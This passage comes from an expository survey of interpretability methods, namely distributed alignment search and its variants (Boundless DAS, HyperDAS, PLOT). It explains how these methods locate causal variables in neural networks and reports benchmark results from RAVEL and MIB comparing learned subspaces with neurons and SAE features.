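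### Results on hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on networks trained for the hierarchical equality task, where the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Each network had three ReLU layers of 16 or 32 neurons, and each object was a random vector. After training on 1.92 million examples, the networks classified every test example correctly, including those with objects absent from the training data.

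The researchers tested three algorithms that all solve the task:

- "Both checks" stores whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, then compares the two.
- "Left check" stores only whether the first pair matches, and does the rest in one final step.
- "First object" stores only which object comes first, and does everything else in the final step.

Each rotation was trained on 640,000 examples of swaps. For "both checks", some examples swapped one variable and others swapped both, using two different source inputs. The answers were evenly balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%. The table shows the IIA in the first layer.

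| Neurons in layer | Dimensions per variable | Both checks | Left check | First object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

"Both checks" reached a perfect score with eight dimensions per variable, but at that size the two subspaces fill the whole 16-neuron layer. Two dimensions per variable were enough for 97%, so a small part of the layer controls most of the network's answers.

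The scores for "first object" stayed at chance, which shows that DAS doesn't find a match for every algorithm that gives the right answers. DAS also scored at chance on small untrained networks, but it scored above chance on very large ones.

The best score for "both checks" was 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third. The later layers may already have combined the two checks into an answer, leaving no separate checks to swap, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

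No choice of whole neurons came close to the learned rotation. The best scores were 0.60 for blocks of neighbouring neurons and 0.73 for the assignment of whole neurons nearest to the learned rotation. To find that assignment, the researchers paired the neuron and coordinate with the largest entry in the rotation matrix, removed both from consideration, and repeated until every neuron had a partner.

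Geiger and colleagues also note that the learned matrices rotate most directions, which they take as a sign that the variables are spread over many neurons. The failure of the neuron baselines is better evidence for this, because turning the axes within a subspace doesn't affect the loss. A learned matrix could therefore rotate most directions even if a few whole neurons spanned the subspace.

DAS took 502 seconds, compared with 31 seconds for the search through 32 blocks of neurons. But the block search covered only a tiny fraction of the about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and testing them all at the same speed would take 19 years. In a short talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) said that being able to search by gradient descent had "really transformed" how his group approached the problem.

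### Results on entailment in BERT

The second experiment used MoNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which one word is replaced by a more general or more specific one, and a "not" reverses the direction of entailment. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT until it solved the task perfectly. They looked for the algorithm's variables only in the 768 activations of the token that BERT uses for classification, because a rotation across all the tokens would have been too large to learn.

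The full algorithm stores two things, whether the sentences contain a negation and whether the first of the two differing words entails the second. The researchers compared it with one algorithm that stores only the relation between the words, and another that stores only the identity of one of them. These are the scores at the ninth of BERT's 12 layers:

| Dimensions per variable | Negation and word relation | Word relation only | Identity of one word |
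|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 128 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

In the perfect alignment for the full algorithm, 256 dimensions carry the relation between the words, another 256 carry negation, and the remaining 256 keep their base values. The nearest assignment of whole neurons scored 0.51. Alignments for the full algorithm scored lower at other layers, reaching at most 0.67 at the seventh and 0.92 at the eleventh, so the choice of layer mattered more than the size of the subspace.

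These results separate the candidate algorithms less clearly than the hierarchical equality results do. In that task, the algorithm that stored only an object's identity scored no better than chance. In BERT, the algorithm that stored only a word's identity scored up to 0.96, so BERT may not have computed the relation between the words by this point.

### Splitting a variable with a second rotation

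A subspace can pass the test for a relation without storing the relation. Suppose it stores two words, "car" and "vehicle", and a later layer computes whether the first entails the second. If we replace the subspace's entire contents with "animal" and "dog", the later layer computes that the first doesn't entail the second. The answer changes exactly as it would if the subspace stored the relation.

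To check for this, Geiger and colleagues looked for smaller variables inside the subspaces they had found:

1. Learn a first rotation that finds a subspace for the relation, and freeze it.
2. Learn a second rotation within that subspace, which may use only half of its dimensions.
3. Train the second rotation on swaps that should change the identity of one word, or of one object in the equality task, and leave the other alone.

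If the subspace stores only the relation, the second rotation should fail, because there is no separate word or object to swap. In BERT it succeeded, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace that had seemed to represent entailment mostly stored the identities of the two words. Swapping one identity could turn "car" and "vehicle" into "car" and "taxi", and BERT's answer would change to fit the new pair.

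In the equality networks, the second rotation scored 0.50 to 0.51, which is chance. Geiger and colleagues concluded that these networks compute an abstract relation of equality and discard the objects themselves. The earlier result for "first object" supports this, since DAS failed to find the first object's identity in any subspace of the whole layer. But neither search could have found an identity that was represented non-linearly, so the networks may keep some trace of the objects that a rotation can't isolate.

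Before this step, the two experiments had looked equally successful, both with perfect IIA. The algorithm for MoNLI correctly predicts the effect of swapping the whole subspace, but it is misleading about where BERT computes the relation. The second rotation needs its own labelled swaps, so a researcher would have to think of the right smaller variable before testing for it.

### Failed searches and scores on new pairs

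Gradient descent doesn't always find the best rotation. In the 16-neuron equality network, "both checks" reached 1.00 with eight dimensions per variable. The eight dimensions for the first pair should therefore also work for "left check", which has the same variable, yet DAS reached only 0.90 when it searched for that variable alone. Similarly, in BERT, the second rotation found a 128-dimensional subspace for a word's identity that scored 0.98. A search of the whole layer for a subspace of the same size reached only 0.93, even though the better subspace was also available to that search.

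Geiger and colleagues say that the starting point matters, so they ran each search from three random points and reported the best result. A low score from DAS is therefore weaker evidence against an algorithm than it may seem.

High scores also need some caution, because the published tables show IIA on the pairs used for training. This hardly matters for the small equality networks, where a 16 × 16 rotation has 256 entries, far too few to memorise the right answers to 640,000 swaps. The BERT rotation has almost 590,000 entries and was trained on 24,000 examples for the full algorithm and 10,000 for each of the others, so it could fit some quirks of its training pairs. The paper also plots accuracy on new pairs during training, and later descriptions of DAS, such as the one in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define IIA on new pairs.

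A subspace learned with DAS can fail on new pairs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looks for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic problems, using a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. The researchers trained it on 1,024 pairs for each of two versions of a model, used a separate set to choose the best of three runs, and tested it on 64 new pairs. Swapping the learned subspace produced the exact answer that the algorithm predicts in 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other, even though each subspace used about half of the 4,096 dimensions. The model may not store the carry in a subspace at that layer and token, or 1,024 pairs may have been too few to find it.

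## Choosing where to look and how large a subspace to allow

A rotation learned with DAS usually applies to a single activation vector, and a transformer has one for every token at every layer. Before training the rotation, the researcher has to choose a layer, a token and the number of dimensions to swap. A poor choice of any of these can make a correct algorithm look wrong.

The layer matters because a network computes a variable at some depth and may stop using it soon afterwards. In BERT, the full entailment algorithm matched much better at some layers than at others. The token matters because attention moves information between tokens, so a variable can be at the end of a name in one layer and at the end of the prompt in a later one. The number of dimensions matters because a subspace that is too small misses part of the variable, while one that is too large includes other variables.

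A search in the wrong place can still score well above chance. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 to answer "true" if *A* and *B* are both true or if *C* is true. DAS found a nearly perfect match for the answer at the last token. At an earlier token, it found a subspace with an IIA of about 0.78. This subspace tracks only *C*, but the answer is the same as *C* whenever *A* and *B* aren't both true, so swaps between such inputs work. Someone who had looked only at that token might have concluded that the network stores a noisy copy of the answer there.

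### What exhaustive search costs

Take a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and a prompt with ten tokens that might hold the variable. Trying ten subspace sizes in every place requires

32 layers × 10 tokens × 10 sizes = 3,200 rotations

for one variable. Training each one from three random starting points, as in the original DAS experiments, makes 9,600 runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, needed about 1.5 hours on one GPU for each alignment in a model of this size. At that rate, the search would take about 20 months on one GPU. Trying all 4,096 sizes, even from a single starting point, would take 224 years.

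Smaller training sets make the search much faster. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) trained 520 rotations on Google's Gemma-2-2B in 510 minutes, one for each combination of two variables, 26 layers and ten subspace sizes, but they used only 200 training pairs and looked only at the last token. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) searched every second layer. For models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, they considered a DAS search over layers infeasible and chose layers by swapping whole vectors instead.

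A wide search also produces good scores by luck. Suppose a researcher tests 3,200 useless subspaces on 200 pairs each, and each subspace has a 50% chance of success on any pair. If the scores are independent, the best one will be about 62%. The researcher therefore has to test the best-scoring subspace again on new pairs.

Rival algorithms can also all pass if each is tested at the layer where it scores best. Trinley and colleagues studied texts that refer to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", after which the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. The model could look up the technician's pronoun, repeat the most recent one, or follow a stereotype and say "he". In all six models they searched this way, they found a subspace for each of the three mechanisms at some layer. The best scores in Gemma-2-9B were 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90. They note that two mechanisms can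 both score well here because their predictions often match. When they reused the learned rotations on data designed to separate the mechanisms, the subspace for the most recent pronoun was distinct, but the other two behaved like one overlapping subspace.

### Boundless DAS

Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS to avoid the search over sizes. It learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation. Gradient descent can't adjust a whole number in tiny steps, so the method replaces the sharp edge of the subspace with a soft one. If a variable occupies the rotated coordinates between the boundaries *b*₁ and *b*₂, coordinate *k* gets the mask value

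*M*ₖ = sigmoid((*k* − *b*₁) / β) × sigmoid((*b*₂ − *k*) / β)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), turns any number *x* into a value between 0 and 1. The temperature β controls how blurred the boundaries are. The swap then mixes the two inputs:

new coordinate = (1 − *M*ₖ) × base + *M*ₖ × source

With boundaries at 0 and 100, the mask values for two coordinates near the upper boundary are:

| Temperature | Coordinate 90 | Coordinate 110 |
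|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Training goes like this:

1. Start at a temperature of 50, so that many coordinates come partly from the source.
2. Rotate the base and source activations, mix them with the mask, rotate back, and let the network finish.
3. Compute the usual DAS loss, and adjust both the rotation and the boundaries.
4. Repeat with new pairs while gradually lowering the temperature to 0.1.
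5. For testing, round every mask value to 0 or 1, which gives an ordinary subspace swap.

The researcher still has to choose the layer and the token. In the example above, Boundless DAS would reduce the 9,600 runs to 960, which would take about 60 days on one GPU.

### The price-range task in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. They prompted it to answer yes only if an amount lies between two prices, as $3.50 does between $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The task is simple because the models available in 2023 failed at most problems with intermediate steps.

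The researchers compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task:

- "Left boundary" stores whether the amount is above the lower price, and does the rest in the final step.
- "Both boundaries" also stores whether the amount is below the upper price.
- "Midpoint" stores the middle of the range, then checks how far the amount is from it.
- "Range" stores the two prices together, then checks whether the amount lies between them.

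Suppose the base has an amount of 1.50 and a range of 2.50 to 7.50. The answer is no because 1.50 is below the range. The source has an amount of 9.50 and a range of 3.50 to 8.50. Under "left boundary", the stored variable is whether the amount is above the lower price, which is true for the source. Swapping this value into the base makes the variable true there too. Since 1.50 is below the base's upper price of 7.50, the answer should become yes.

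Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples and tested on 1,000 new ones. They searched seven of the 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, and kept the best of three starting points. The table compares the best IIA with the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Random rotation | Best learned rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.50 | 0.90 |
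| Both boundaries | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Range | 0.60 | 0.72 |

IIA can exceed the model's 85% accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error. The two boundary algorithms are compatible, since "left boundary" is a simplification of "both boundaries". The results therefore favour comparing the amount with the two prices over the other two approaches. However, Alpaca might follow an algorithm that nobody tested.

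Scores for the boundary algorithms were high around layer 10 at a token just after the amount, dropped over the next four tokens, and were high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca makes the comparisons early and later copies the results to the last token. Someone who searched only the last token in early layers would have missed the comparisons.

The researchers then checked whether alignments learned in one setting worked in another:

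- They trained "left boundary" on the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one.
- They put irrelevant sentences before the instruction, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap." The best IIA for "both boundaries" was 0.83.
- They asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". The best IIA was again 0.83. Scores fell mainly at the last token in the top layers, where the model may already be choosing the answer word.

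These tests are the strongest part of the study, because a high score alone can be an artefact of training. Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights. The method reached an IIA of up to 69%, slightly more than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. It could also find subspaces that made the random model favour the words "dog" and "give". But these alignments scored 0% on all the transfer tests.

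### HyperDAS

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to choose the tokens and the subspace. The researcher still picks the layer, and describes the variable in words, such as "the country of a city". With the base prompt "Vienna is in" and the source prompt "I love Paris", the method works as follows:

1. The second network takes in the description and the language model's activations on both prompts.
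2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, as well as the option of leaving a base token alone. Here it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. It computes a vector *v* and reflects a fixed set of perpendicular directions using the matrix *I* − 2*vv*ᵀ / (*v*ᵀ*v*). Reflection preserves angles, so the new directions are also perpendicular. They span the subspace to swap.
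4. It swaps that subspace between the paired tokens, and the language model should answer "France".

The pairings are soft weights during training, much like the masks in Boundless DAS, but during testing each base token can take values from at most one source token.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama 3 8B with the RAVEL benchmark. The score averages how often a swap changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves other attributes unchanged. HyperDAS scored 84.7%, using 128 of the 4,096 dimensions. Multi-task DAS, which trains for both goals but always swaps at the last token of the name, scored 76.0%. HyperDAS took 2.4 times as much computation per pass through the data as multi-task DAS, which is less than running multi-task DAS at three different tokens would take. It also needed less memory for all 23 attributes, 68 GB compared with 110 GB for multi-task DAS, which learns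 a separate rotation for each attribute.

The second network also learned shortcuts. It could detect which attribute the base prompt was about, so it skipped the swap whenever that wasn't the attribute it was supposed to change. This would earn a good score without separating the attributes. Sun and colleagues fixed this by hiding the part of the prompt that identified the attribute. They also penalized the network for spreading one source token's state over many base tokens.

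Even with these safeguards, HyperDAS often read a city's attribute from the last token of the source name but wrote it into the second-to-last token of the base name. Sun and colleagues argue that a method that has located a variable should read and write it in the same place. A version they pushed to treat both prompts alike averaged 76.9%, nearly eliminating HyperDAS's lead over multi-task DAS. Most of that loss came from verbs, one of the five kinds of entity in the benchmark. On the other four, the modified version averaged 80.5%, compared with 81.8% for the original and 75.6% for multi-task DAS.

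### PLOT

Chang and colleagues designed PLOT to find promising places before training any rotations. It compares the effects of swapping each variable in the algorithm with the effects of swapping parts of the network:

1. Swap each variable in the algorithm on a set of input pairs, and record how the output changes. This list of changes is the variable's signature.
2. Swap the whole activation vector at each layer of the network on the same pairs, and record a signature for each layer.
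3. Match variables to layers using optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move weight from one set of points to another. Moving weight from a variable to a layer costs the squared distance between their signatures.
4. Test the layers that receive the most weight on new pairs, and keep the best one for each variable.
5. Train DAS only at those layers, or repeat the matching with smaller parts of them.

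For example, suppose that swapping variable *A* changes the answer on the first two of three pairs, giving the signature (1, 1, 0), and variable *B* has the signature (0, 1, 1). Layer 5 has the signature (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), layer 6 has (0.1, 0.9, 0.7), and layer 7 has no effect. The squared distance from *A* is 0.06 to layer 5 and 1.31 to layer 6. From *B*, it is 1.66 to layer 5 and 0.11 to layer 6. Matching *A* to layer 5 and *B* to layer 6 therefore gives the smallest total distance.

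Standard optimal transport would also force some weight onto layer 7, because every layer has to receive its share. Chang and colleagues use a version that can leave layers unmatched. For one variable on Gemma-2-2B, the standard version chose a layer that scored 0% in all five runs, while their version chose layers that scored 69 to 78%.

The Gemma task was to answer multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The two variables are the position of the correct option and its letter.

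| Method | IIA for position | IIA for letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 |
| PLOT, then DAS | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 |
| PLOT without DAS | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 |

PLOT followed by DAS was two points less accurate but took one-twentieth of the time. PLOT without DAS swaps principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A simpler method that learns which principal components to keep scored 0.857 in 15 minutes.

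Most of PLOT's benefit seems to come from searching layers before smaller parts, rather than from optimal transport. When Chang and colleagues used groups of neurons instead of principal components, this two-stage search raised the average from 0.596 to 0.833. Replacing optimal transport with weights based directly on each part's IIA gave 0.853 in half the time, although optimal transport reached 0.862 with a different kind of signature.

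On hierarchical equality, PLOT scored 0.993 in 4 seconds using individual neurons, and DAS scored 0.997 in 184 seconds. PLOT's score is surprising because whole neurons reached only 0.73 in the original DAS experiments. The scores of 0.993 and 0.73 aren't directly comparable, since Chang and colleagues trained on only 100 different objects, and PLOT can exaggerate or weaken a neuron's change instead of copying its source value exactly.

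### When the subspace is very large

If the subspace has as many dimensions as the activation vector, the rotation makes no difference and DAS swaps the whole vector. A high IIA then shows that the vector carries enough information to produce the predicted answers, but the swap doesn't separate the variable from anything else in the vector.

Swapping a smaller subspace can also replace the whole vector, if the subspace contains the difference between source and base for every pair. The differences for 200 training pairs span at most 200 dimensions, so a 200-dimensional subspace can contain them all. In one of Chang and colleagues' runs, DAS trained on 200 pairs and selected 512 dimensions for the letter. A subspace of that size could contain every difference, though training may not have found one that does.

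Random subspaces also become more powerful as they grow. On average, swapping *k* random dimensions out of *d* moves the activations *k*/*d* of the way toward the source along any fixed direction. Swapping a random half of the dimensions moves them halfway, which may be enough to change many answers. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), the best scores on RAVEL tracked those of a random subspace at every layer. By contrast, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that swaps in Llama-3.1 70B clearly beat swaps of random subspaces of the same size throughout the range from 64 to 2,048 dimensions, though they also became more effective as the subspace grew.

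Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing every learned subspace with swapping the whole vector, which requires no training. They also found that swapping a DAS subspace often changes the output more than swapping the whole vector does, largely because the training objective rewards bigger effects. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that DAS has isolated the variable more cleanly.

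In Alpaca, each boundary variable took up 5 to 10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. A yes-or-no variable could fit in a single direction, so a subspace this large leaves room for other information. The loss Wu and colleagues give does not penalize size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds a size penalty and reports perfect IIA for a different variable with about 12 of 2,048 dimensions in Pythia-1.4b. Trying several sizes can also reveal small subspaces. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), IIA-style scores on Qwen2.5-3B rose from 0.88 with one dimension to 1.00 with four, compared with 0.58 for swaps without a learned subspace. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports 99.9% with 16 dimensions.

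A large subspace that passes the test supports the claim that information about the variable goes through that vector. To claim that the network stores the variable there as a separate unit, a researcher needs either a much smaller subspace or a further test for other variables inside the large one. The second rotation that found word identities in BERT is a test of this kind. The layer can also remain uncertain. In the run where the full search chose 512 dimensions at layer 20 for the letter, the PLOT-guided search chose 128 dimensions at layer 24, and the two methods' average scores for that variable differ by 0.001.

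## Results in language models and comparison with other units

Individual studies are hard to compare because they use different models, tasks and pairs of inputs. Benchmarks make the comparison fairer by testing neurons, SAE features and learned subspaces on the same swaps. Case studies are narrower, but they can show how a model produces a particular behaviour.

### Changing a city's continent but not its language

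Huang and colleagues designed the RAVEL benchmark in 2024 to test whether a method can change one attribute of something without changing its other attributes. The largest category has 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. Suppose a researcher has found a unit that seems to store a city's continent. They save its value while the model processes "Tokyo is a large city", then insert it at the token for "Paris" in two other prompts:

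- "Paris is in the continent of" should now lead to "Asia" instead of "Europe".
- "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French".

The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The Iso score (for "isolation") is the share that leave the other attributes alone. RAVEL averages the two:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

If the model already answers correctly, a swap that does nothing has a Cause of 0% and an Iso of 100%, which average to 50%. Swapping the whole activation vector tends to change every attribute at once, which raises Cause but lowers Iso.

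Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B at the last token of each name and kept the best layer for each method. For "neurons", they trained a mask to select which coordinates of the residual stream to swap. They trained the multi-task versions for both Cause and Iso, and the ordinary ones only for Cause.

| Unit | Labels used to find it | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
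| Whole vector | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Only to choose among them | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | Only to choose among them | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe subspace | Attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons | Expected answers after swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neurons, multi-task | Expected answers after swaps | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS subspace | Expected answers after swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
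| DAS subspace, multi-task | Expected answers after swaps | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Several of these scores are below the 50% that a swap with no effect should get. Methods with more supervision mostly rank higher. The SAE features were also at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues chose among them with a linear probe, which can pick features that don't affect the answer.

Multi-task DAS did best with a subspace of about 4% of the dimensions. Intervening on the subspaces found by ordinary DAS often changed attributes other than the target. For example, intervening on its subspace for the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

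Every supervised method had trouble separating some pairs of attributes, notably country from language and latitude from longitude. This may be due more to the model than to the methods. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so a perfect score would require a model that can place Paris in Japan and in Europe at once. The attributes became easier to separate in deeper layers. Multi-task DAS's Iso score for country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

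### Comparing units across several tasks

CausalGym, another benchmark from 2024, covers grammatical tasks. It measures how far a swap shifts the odds between two answers, as Tanyel and Ayvaz explain, while RAVEL counts how often the answer is the expected one. If a model gives "he" nine times the probability of "she" before a swap, and "she" nine times the probability of "he" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 81, and the score is the logarithm of 81, about 4.4. This measure detects shifts that are too small to change the answer. But it also gives the largest effect the highest score, even if the algorithm predicts a smaller one.

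The broadest comparison so far comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its causal-variable track uses Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, though not every model on every task. The tasks and their variables are:

- Multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA) or school science (ARC). The variables are the position of the correct option and its letter.
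- Questions about the country, continent or language of a city, taken from RAVEL.
- Two-digit addition, where the variable is whether the ones column produces a carry.
- Indirect object identification, where the variables describe the name that appears twice in a sentence.

In the multiple-choice tasks, some source questions change both the position of the correct option and the letters. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the answer is D. In the source question, the correct option is second and has the letter Q. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the letter of the second option in the base, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer Q.

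Indirect object identification (IOI) is one of the most studied tasks in interpretability. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". John is the subject, and Mary, who receives the apple, is the indirect object. Earlier researchers found four attention heads in GPT-2 Small that make the model less likely to repeat the subject. These heads carry two signals, one for which name is the subject and one for its position in the sentence. MIB tests whether a method can swap the two signals separately.

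For IOI, the algorithm predicts by how much the model's raw score for "Mary" should exceed its score for "John", so the benchmark reports the average squared error. DAS had an error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name. Neurons had errors of 2.22 and 2.35, principal components 2.24 and 2.33, and whole heads 2.45 and 2.82. DAS has a clear advantage for the name and a negligible one for position.

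All the other tasks use IIA, measured on examples that the model answers correctly without a swap. The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B in percent. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
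| MCQA, letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| ARC, position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has a higher layer average than neurons for 17 of the 18 pairs of model and variable. The exception is the carry in Gemma, where every method scored near chance. SAE features have a lower average than neurons in all 16 cases where the benchmark tested both. Principal components did worst on MCQA, probably because that task has only about 100 training examples.

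Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions spanning multiple neurons are generally better units than neurons, and that SAE features are no better than neurons. Here too, "neurons" means coordinates of the residual stream. These have no special standing in principle, which makes it more surprising that SAE features do no better.

The best-layer scores for the letter are weak evidence about the choice of unit, because swapping the whole vector also reaches 100%. The last token at that layer may contain little besides the answer. The average over layers separates the methods better.

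A swap with no effect would score about 50% on the city tests, because the answer should stay the same in half of them. The best result for the country, 64%, is modest against that baseline. For this reason, Chang and colleagues object to mixing swaps that should change the variable with swaps that shouldn't, and report accuracy separately for each.

Small differences in score also mean little, because the benchmark's scores come from single training runs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* repeated one MCQA experiment three times and found a spread of ±0.9 points, about as much as one test pair contributes to the score.

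### Why supervision helps, and what SAEs can do without it

DAS has an advantage in these benchmarks because it trains each subspace on the same kind of swap that the benchmark later measures. An SAE's directions are fixed before anyone has named the variable, and the researcher can only choose among them. Suppose the country varies along a direction halfway between two SAE features. DAS can rotate its subspace to match that direction exactly, while a mask over SAE features would have to swap both features, along with any other information they encode.

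DAS is supervised, so Mueller and colleagues treat its scores as a "skyline", a target for unsupervised methods. The gap between SAEs and DAS doesn't show that SAE features are bad units. The gap between SAE features and neurons is stronger evidence against them, because in MIB both were selected with the same kind of mask and the same labels.

The main defence of SAEs is that these benchmarks test the wrong skill. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be the weaker tool when the researcher already knows the concept, but argues that they are especially powerful for discovering unknown concepts. For example, someone auditing a model could look through its SAE features for a bias that nobody had suspected. DAS can't do this because it starts from a proposed variable and pairs of inputs with known answers. An SAE dictionary can also be used to study many questions after a single training run,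 while DAS needs a new subspace for each variable.

This seems right, but an SAE's dictionary can also miss features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering a model. It describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, and cautions that the features are not guaranteed to be exhaustive.

Another defence of SAEs is that their poor results come from how researchers choose features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that respond to a concept in the input from features that influence the output, and argues that SAEs did poorly in earlier steering tests because the tests didn't select for the second kind. This could explain part of the weak SAE result in the original RAVEL experiments, which used a probe to choose features, but not the result in MIB, where training selected features for their effect on the answer.

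There is also reason to doubt that a good RAVEL score reflects what an SAE learned in training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose core components were frozen at random values. One kind of trained SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on RAVEL, and the frozen versions scored about as well. A large random dictionary may contain enough directions for a selection method to find some that work. Random subspaces had also scored about as well as learned ones on RAVEL in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. A study that reports RAVEL scores should therefore include a random control.

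### Results since MIB

Other unsupervised units have done better than SAE features. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into up to 32,000 overlapping regions. Each region has a centre and ten directions along which activations near that centre tend to vary. The method describes an activation in two steps:

1. Find the region that best explains the activation, and take the region's centre.
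2. Add an offset within the region's own ten-dimensional subspace.

For example, one region in Llama-3.1-8B covers film and fiction genres. Moving an activation toward the region's centre makes words such as "thriller" and "sitcom" more likely, and individual directions within the region separate themes such as fantasy and detective stories.

Shafran and colleagues tested these units on MIB, using the benchmark's labels only to choose which centres and directions to swap. The scores are in percent:

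| Model and variable | SAE features | Regions | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1, MCQA position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

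Regions beat SAE features throughout and roughly match DAS on continents, but they are far behind DAS on the position of an answer. Using only the centres in Gemma barely changed the scores for cities but lowered the score for position from 80% to 39%. It makes sense that a city's continent depends on which region its activation is in, since cities on the same continent appear in similar texts. The position of an answer is a temporary detail of one prompt, so a method that groups activations by topic is unlikely to isolate it.

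Supervised methods have also improved. In the shared task that extended MIB, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the simpler of the team's two versions raised the best score for the country in Llama from 64% to 79%, and the score for language from 70% to 79%. It did not improve the score for the carry. *Findings* warns that very flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and asks for more controls. The more complex version used its extra network only during training, so part of its gain may come from a better search for the subspace.

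### Months, weekdays and base-10 addition

A benchmark score doesn't explain how a model uses the variable. Feucht and colleagues investigated this in a 2026 study of questions such as "What is six months after August?" When the question goes around the cycle at most once, Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours.

The researchers started with an algorithm that has three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. Suppose the base asks for two months after April and the source for six months after October. Replacing the base's starting month with the source's should change the answer to December, two months after October.

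The researchers trained DAS separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, after every attention part and every MLP, at the last token of the prompt. All four searches pointed to the MLP in layer 18. Just before it, swaps of the two inputs in the month, weekday and hour questions succeeded more than 95% of the time. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, and accuracy for the resulting month reached 100% soon afterwards. The best subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and addition, out of 4,096. These were usually the largest sizes they tried.

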